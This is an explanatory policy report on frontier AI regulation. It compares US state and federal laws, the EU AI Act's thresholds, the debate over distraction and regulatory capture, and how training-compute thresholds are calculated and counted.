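SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Earnest's loan models could never have met that definition, no matter how many applicants they treated unfairly, because the harm came from thousands of separate decisions.

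### The laws on automated decisions

Other state laws cover decisions like those. Maldonado describes the law on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data as a separate layer that governs how people use a system rather than how they build it. Colorado, California and Illinois each have such laws, and two of those states also have a frontier law.

Colorado has replaced its broad AI act of 2024 with a statute on automated decision-making technology. It covers tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Companies that use these tools must tell people about them. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the tool's role and let the person correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must give these companies the documentation they need. The duties start in January 2027.

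California's privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses that use personal data in tools that fully or largely replace human judgement in significant decisions. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the decision if asked, and in many cases let people opt out. They too have until January 2027 to comply.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

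The table sets the frontier rules beside the others.

| Law | Trigger | Who has duties | Harm addressed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk chapter | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model providers | Large-scale harm, such as cyber attacks or loss of control | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
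| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Catastrophic risk | $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk chapter | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Providers and deployers | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
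| Colorado automated-decision statute | A tool materially influences an important decision | Deployers and developers | Unfair or unexplained decisions | $20,000 per violation |
| California automated-decision rules | A tool largely replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Businesses under the state privacy law | Loss of privacy and control over decisions | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
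| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI used in employment decisions | Employers | Discrimination | Damages and other civil-rights remedies |

An employer in Chicago would have the same duties whether its hiring tool ran on a simple statistical model or on Fable 5.2. If it chose Fable, Anthropic could not meet the employer's duties because it does not make the hiring decisions, and the employer could not meet Anthropic's because it cannot secure the model's parameters.

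### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as mainly about model safety and effects on the workforce. A few days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer certain models for government testing before release. His administration had proposed mandatory vetting in May.

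The draft would turn much of the three state laws into federal law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would also give CAISI, the federal body that tested Kimi K3, a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether they had followed their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

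In July the sponsors put the frontier rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and sorts developers into three tiers, with each tier taking on all the duties of the one below:

- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
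- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed body to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

The bill would make the theft of a model's parameters a reportable incident even if no one had yet been harmed, which would close the gap in the state laws.

Unlike the three state laws, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The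 bill would also limit the government, because no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route. This emergency power, with its deadlines and court review, is a compromise between the licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to them, but it depends on officials recognising the danger in time.

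### The line as a boundary between federal and state power

Both proposals would prevent states from making or enforcing certain AI laws, a restriction called *preemption*. A year earlier, Congress had considered a much broader version, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

The June draft is narrower. It would ban state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. States could still regulate the use and deployment of AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection should not depend on where someone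 lives. This argument fits frontier models well because a developer trains a model once and cannot easily make 50 versions, whereas a lender already deals with different lending laws in different states.

Under this ban, states could not make any rule that a court classified as one about development. The ban would most clearly block SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Illinois rules on discrimination by employers would probably survive. Many other laws are harder to classify, because they give duties to both developers and deployers, or require paperwork before a company sells a system. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which probably concerns deployment if it controls how a company offers its chatbot to the public. But if the law requires the company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model, a court might decide that it concerns development. American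 Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists where this line falls among the draft's open questions.

Another problem is that "the development of AI models" covers much more than frontier AI, including the development of credit and hiring models. If a state required the maker of a hiring model to test it for racial bias before selling it, the ban might well apply, yet the draft's own frontier duties would not cover that maker. For three years, there might be nobody with the power to enforce such a rule.

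The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by naming the subjects that states could no longer regulate: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and reports of safety incidents. It expressly leaves states free to protect children from harmful AI and to decide how their own agencies buy and use AI. Trahan's summary says the ban is aimed at the three state frontier laws and similar ones. The table shows the likely effect of each proposal on four kinds of state rule.

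| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risk | Barred for three years | Barred |
| Lenders may not discriminate, with or without AI | Kept | Kept |
| Makers of hiring models must test them for bias before sale | Possibly barred | Probably kept, since bias is not a catastrophic risk |
| Chatbot companies must keep self-harm content from children | Kept, unless it dictates how to train the model | Kept |

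The FRONTIER Act has a gap of its own, however. Its duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its ban on state laws refers to "an AI model" of any size. If a developer used distillation to make a small model with much of the hacking ability of a large one, and training stayed below the threshold, the developer would have no federal duties under the bill, and no state could require it to disclose or report catastrophic risks. New York could not bring back the rule on distilled models that it dropped in March. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so lowering it would take an act of Congress. The ban on state laws also has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

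The word "new" in the ban may also cause trouble. The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new" obligations on developers in these subjects. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, since they have applied since January 2026. Trahan's summary suggests otherwise, but a court might give more weight to the bill's text.

States would keep some role in either case. Their attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal law, but states could no longer set stricter terms. A large developer now faces the shortest reporting deadline and the toughest audit rule among the states whose laws apply to it, and a state that considers these too weak can pass a stronger law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of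 rules. The case for a single standard is stronger for frontier models than for most AI, but the patchwork is less of a burden than it might have been because the three state laws have already converged on California's wording.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that members of the new Congress want stronger AI rules, but any bill must survive a possible veto from a president who favours light regulation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The New York and Illinois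 frontier laws take effect in January 2027, the month the new Congress meets.

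## Does a separate regime for frontier AI neglect present harms or favour large firms?

In the summer of 2026, the EU began to enforce its rules for the most capable models and postponed its rules for AI in hiring and credit by 16 months. In May, Colorado had repealed a duty to prevent discrimination by AI before the duty took effect. Both events could support the objection that fear of future catastrophe draws effort away from present harm. Critics also complain that frontier rules protect the few companies able to build frontier models. The same people often make both objections, but testing them requires different evidence.

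### The distraction objection

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international trade union federations. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they called the summit a "closed door event" that dwelt on speculation about remote risks. They listed harms people already faced, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They thought that solving these problems would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

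Other critics are more dismissive of talk of catastrophe. Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, say the real threat from AI is harms such as wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a similar argument, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues for rejecting it. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) points out that Americans used the idea of an open frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and warns that the metaphor could excuse similar behaviour by AI companies. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher quoted in *Frontier AI* (Nerlich, 2023), attributed the term to OpenAI and said that the British government had let the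 industry set the summit's agenda.

The objection holds only if talk of catastrophe causes the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may have caused the worry. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

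The usual reply is that the two sets of rules can operate at the same time, though legislators may not find time for both. Maldonado suggests that the two sets should refer to each other where useful. Some campaigners against present harms also favour different rules for different kinds of AI. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets grocery prices.

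### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

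Three of the four groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then answered questions about how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

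The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction objection were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

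| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

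Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the objection predicts, although only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, did not recur in the third. The third experiment's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of that size unlikely, at least among Americans. The experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

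This is good evidence about the short-term effect of a few headlines, but years of coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also measured people's worries, which do not compete as political priorities do. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

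A message test with 1,063 people gave results consistent with the experiments. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. The public does not seem worried enough about catastrophe to set other worries aside. Ministers could still be, since they hear directly from AI executives and researchers.

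### Why Europe and Colorado retreated

The European delay supports the critics' fears less than it first appears to. It left the duties on general-purpose models alone, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but those duties had already applied for three months when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the high-risk rules were less ready. Besides the missing standards, the Commission cited the late appointment of national authorities and the risk of higher compliance costs.

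Industry had also pressed hard for a delay. The Reuters story *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) described the proposal as partly an attempt to head off criticism from large technology companies. The law firm Slaughter and May says the Commission had publicly insisted it would not delay the act, and attributes the change to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration.

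Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers. The two campaign groups report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes the largest technology companies, asked for the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the standards came out. Meta asked the EU to pause implementing and enforcing the whole act.

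A resemblance between a lobbying paper and a law does not prove that one caused the other, since missing standards were a good reason for delay whoever raised it. Meta's request would also have covered the frontier rules, but those already applied and were not delayed. The companies got a delay only for the unfinished rules. None of these accounts blames the frontier rules for that delay. Some critics of the delay also have concerns other than neglect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the high-risk rules demand too much and criticises the EU for buying time instead of fixing them.

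The evidence from Colorado is clearer, because the state has no frontier law that could have competed with its law on discrimination. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that SB 189 removed the requirements for reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments. These were the parts of the law meant to prevent unfair decisions. The remaining provisions mostly help people find out about a decision and challenge it afterwards.

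The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that almost as soon as Governor Jared Polis signed the law in 2024, he joined its main sponsor and the state's attorney general in promising to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) adds that venture capitalists and other business leaders feared it would hold back innovation. Attempts at a compromise failed in 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the law as excessive regulation. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to overturn it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The attorney general then agreed to suspend enforcement, and the legislature passed the rewrite by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

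Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that the 2024 law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, blamed its replacement on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. He also said that the Trump administration had chosen a different direction. But a coalition of labour and consumer groups called the new law "a good first step", and Marmor and colleagues point out that it covers some simple software that the old one did not.

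Industry pressure, worries about cost and federal hostility explain Colorado's retreat well, and fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to have played a part. California and Illinois have both frontier laws and rules on automated decisions. Three states are too few to prove much, but if frontier laws crowded out other laws, one would expect the opposite pattern.

Frontier legislation could still directly damage laws on present harms by taking power away from the states. The federal draft of June 2026 might have done this to state rules on bias in hiring models. If Congress passed such a law, the critics would have a strong example.

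### Do frontier rules protect the largest companies?

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The signatories of the 2023 letter suspected it at the Bletchley summit, because the companies that built frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for those systems.

Rules can favour large companies when complying costs the same whatever a company's size. Suppose that writing a safety framework, keeping it up to date and paying for an audit cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and half for a start-up that earns $10 million, which might close as a result.

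Legislators have answered this by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties in both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The start-up in the example would not need the framework or the audit, so the cost would fall on its larger rivals. This approach has won over some people who usually distrust regulation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, supports SB 53 because it is narrow and relies on disclosure instead of approval before release. It also raises concerns that large developers must file summaries every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that five or ten more states might each write their own definition.

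Exemptions do not help as much with reputation. If hospitals and government agencies treated a published framework or an audit as proof of safety, an exempt start-up could lose them as customers even if its model was less dangerous. Licences would make this worse, because they would in effect create a government list of approved developers that newcomers would have to wait to join. If regulators took "safe" to mean that a company controls who uses its model, no open-weight model could qualify. The state laws do not require developers to get approval, so this criticism applies more to the licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023 and to the mandatory vetting that the US administration proposed in May 2026.

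Some of large firms' advantage arises without any law, so repealing every frontier law would not remove it. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April, a small security company that was not among them had to wait for access.

The behaviour of large companies is mixed evidence for the theory that incumbents want such rules. Some of Anderljung's co-authors worked for leading AI companies, which fits the theory, but Meta's request for a pause does not fit it. The lobbying in Brussels shows that large companies have influence, but they used it to loosen rules, which is a different problem from using rules to keep out competitors.

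### What does compliance cost?

Both sides give few figures when they argue about cost. Maldonado calls frontier duties on harmless models a "compliance tax" but does not estimate its size. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings from its digital reforms at up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, not only AI. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no figures on what its new rules would cost businesses (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

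The European and Colorado complaints are mainly about rules on the *use* of AI. These rules apply to far more businesses than frontier laws do, including many small ones, so fixed costs may be a more serious problem there.

The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish a safety framework would apply to frontier developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. At the invented price of $5 million a year, compliance would add about 1.5% to that minimum. The cost of computing power would keep out far more challengers than the paperwork. Delay could be more expensive than the paperwork. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the company's best model for about eleven weeks, so a compulsory six-week review would have used up more than half that time. A company with several models in development could absorb such a wait more easily than a challenger with one.

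There is little sign so far that frontier laws have closed the market to competitors. Seven laboratories were still competing at the frontier in May 2026, and open-weight models were catching up. But the oldest state frontier law has applied for less than a year.

### Evidence that would change minds

Critics who fear that frontier rules distract from present harms would have less reason to worry if the EU's high-risk duties began in December 2027 as planned and regulators had enough staff to enforce them, or if states with frontier laws went on to strengthen their rules on automated decisions. Supporters of frontier rules should be concerned if budgets and committee records showed money and hearings moving from discrimination to catastrophic risk. This evidence could come from parliamentary calendars and agencies' staffing figures, but not from surveys.

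The most useful evidence on regulatory capture would come from companies near the legal thresholds. If developers kept their revenue or spending just below a threshold, or sold themselves to larger rivals and gave compliance as the reason, the rules would be protecting incumbents. The same would be true if public agencies refused to buy from any developer without a frontier audit. Critics should reconsider if published accounts showed that compliance cost little, and if new companies kept growing past the thresholds while the largest developers lobbied against the duties that apply only to them.

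## How does a training-compute threshold work?

The EU's systemic-risk rules and the three American frontier laws all set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would take ten times as many.

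### Why more compute has meant more ability

Developers use training compute to make a model larger and to train it on more data. A larger model has more parameters for storing patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers measure the result as *loss*, or how badly the model predicts text. Loss has fallen steadily as compute has risen, a relationship researchers describe with *scaling laws*. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a roughly similar proportion, so a threshold has to move a long way to make much difference.

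As a model gets better at prediction, it tends to gain other abilities. For example, a model that can solve a mathematics problem can much more easily predict the last line of the worked solution. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training with more compute, data and power has consistently improved performance.

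Lawmakers care about risk, however, and compute is only an indirect measure of it. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although even larger models sometimes did better again. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how good society's defences are. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more, but these models also make fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

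### Counting the operations

For a *dense* language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training data.

The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs for each parameter on each token. To make a prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards from the error in the prediction, calculating how the error depends on the parameter, so that it can adjust the parameter, and how the error depends on the input, so that it can pass the correction back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, which makes four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as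 comparing tokens with one another, so it slightly underestimates the total.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | US line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 37 billion parameters active per token, 14.8 trillion tokens | 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

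The 400-billion-parameter model is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model in the bottom row has the same figures as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them to process each token, a design known as *mixture of experts*. The unused parameters add almost no arithmetic, so N has to be the number of active ones. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

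If the design is secret, an outsider can instead estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At full speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, a normal figure for training.

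A law also has to specify which operations count. Most of the computing traditionally went into *pre-training*, the long first run on a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model with further training, such as *fine-tuning* on selected examples. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests adding everything together, including the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Other companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and each version would need a new calculation if fine-tuning counted.

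By late 2025, according to Transformer, the later stages of training had grown so much that their cost was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards would be above the American threshold if the law counts both stages, but below it if the law counts only pre-training.

### Why lawmakers like it

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the plan, before training begins. For example, the 400-billion-parameter model in the table would cross the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training begins.

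A compute threshold is also hard to evade without weakening the model. A developer trying to stay below a limit on test scores could make its model do badly on that particular test while keeping its other abilities. Staying below a compute limit with the same methods would mean training a weaker model. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

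They also argue that outsiders can check compute without learning trade secrets. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the training data or the model's design. So far, this advantage is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the rules it examines comes with an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report or to discover undisclosed training runs.

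The largest developers also own data centres, so there may be no cloud company to ask. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Training one model on all of it at 40% of top speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two days. An outsider who knew the building's size could not tell whether the chips had been used during those two days to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

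Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion article, replies that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, given the risk of getting caught. This is convincing for an entire secret training run, but less so for a company whose total is just above the threshold and that has some freedom in deciding which operations to count.

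Finally, compute costs money, so a threshold exempts small developers without a separate rule about size. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for the main training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. They assumed a low rental price and left out staff and experiments. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars for 10²⁵, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts it at more than $100 million for 10²⁶. At any of these prices, a university department or a young start-up is unlikely to cross the American threshold by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the few companies capable of frontier training runs carry them out only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on the industry low.

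The exemption shrinks as chips improve. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of compute falls by 90% in just under six years, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about as much in 2030 as a run of 10²⁵ did in 2024.

### Where the two numbers came from

The American figure of 10²⁶ first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about their plans to train "dual-use foundation models", how they protected the parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. It defined these models mainly by what they could do, such as helping people without expertise to make biological weapons. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the figure was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce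 wrote a more detailed technical definition, which the department was to update regularly.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI believes crossed the line, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out the following month. So while the order was in force, the threshold for general-purpose models could apply only to models that companies were planning or training. The number was meant to last only until officials could write a better one, but by then California legislators had already copied it into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They later put it in SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied it from there, so three state laws now use it to determine who has duties.

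The EU settled on its threshold of 10²⁵ during the final negotiations over the AI Act in December 2023. Few models had reached it by then. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI's list also includes GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection AI's Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all announced in November or December 2023.

The EU's threshold was about half the compute used to train GPT-4, so it covered the best models people were already using. The American threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's compute, above every model in existence. A threshold that high makes sense for what Transformer calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might.

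The thresholds also have different legal effects. The American threshold alone determined whether a general-purpose model fell under the order's reporting rules. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

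### How many models have crossed each line?

Epoch AI believes that 33 of the publicly known models on its list were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and it cannot rule out 22 others. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. In 2024, about two models a month reached this threshold. If that pace has continued, the total is now above 60.

Very few models have a published estimate above 10²⁶. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labels this speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run.

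Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects many more. It estimates the largest training run of each future year from hardware spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010. Spending on the biggest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion in its "conservative" scenario and reaches $1 trillion by 2030 in its "aggressive" one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the same database to forecast how many models will exceed the EU's threshold.

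| Line | Date | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ | September 2026 | 2 or 3 known | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (range 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | About 235 (range 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The gap between the three known models and the projected 30 has at least two likely causes. Developers publish less about training than they used to. The count of three includes none of the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2026, so it is almost certainly too low. Growth in the largest runs may also have slowed for a time. OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it, and in late 2025 an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of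 10²⁷ operations until 2027. It is hard to tell from public information how much each cause contributes.

Other published counts conflict with these. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that the number of models above the EU's threshold had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks, citing Epoch AI for both numbers. That jump cannot have happened, because Epoch AI had already found more than 30 by June 2025. The lower number may have covered only models with good data. Nine of the 33 models on the current list have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates.

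Counts also depend on what someone treats as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 together because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI's projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or have many users, so they miss some models far behind the frontier.

The estimates are rough too. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates within that factor of the EU's line, so outsiders can't be sure which side some of them belong on. Developers can tell from their own records, which a legal threshold relies on.

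### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a trigger for duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Regulators would ideally sort models by risk, but good measures of risk are slow and expensive, and most require a finished model. Training compute is cheap to measure and known early. Because it is a crude measure of risk, Heim and Koessler conclude that heavier duties should depend on better measures.

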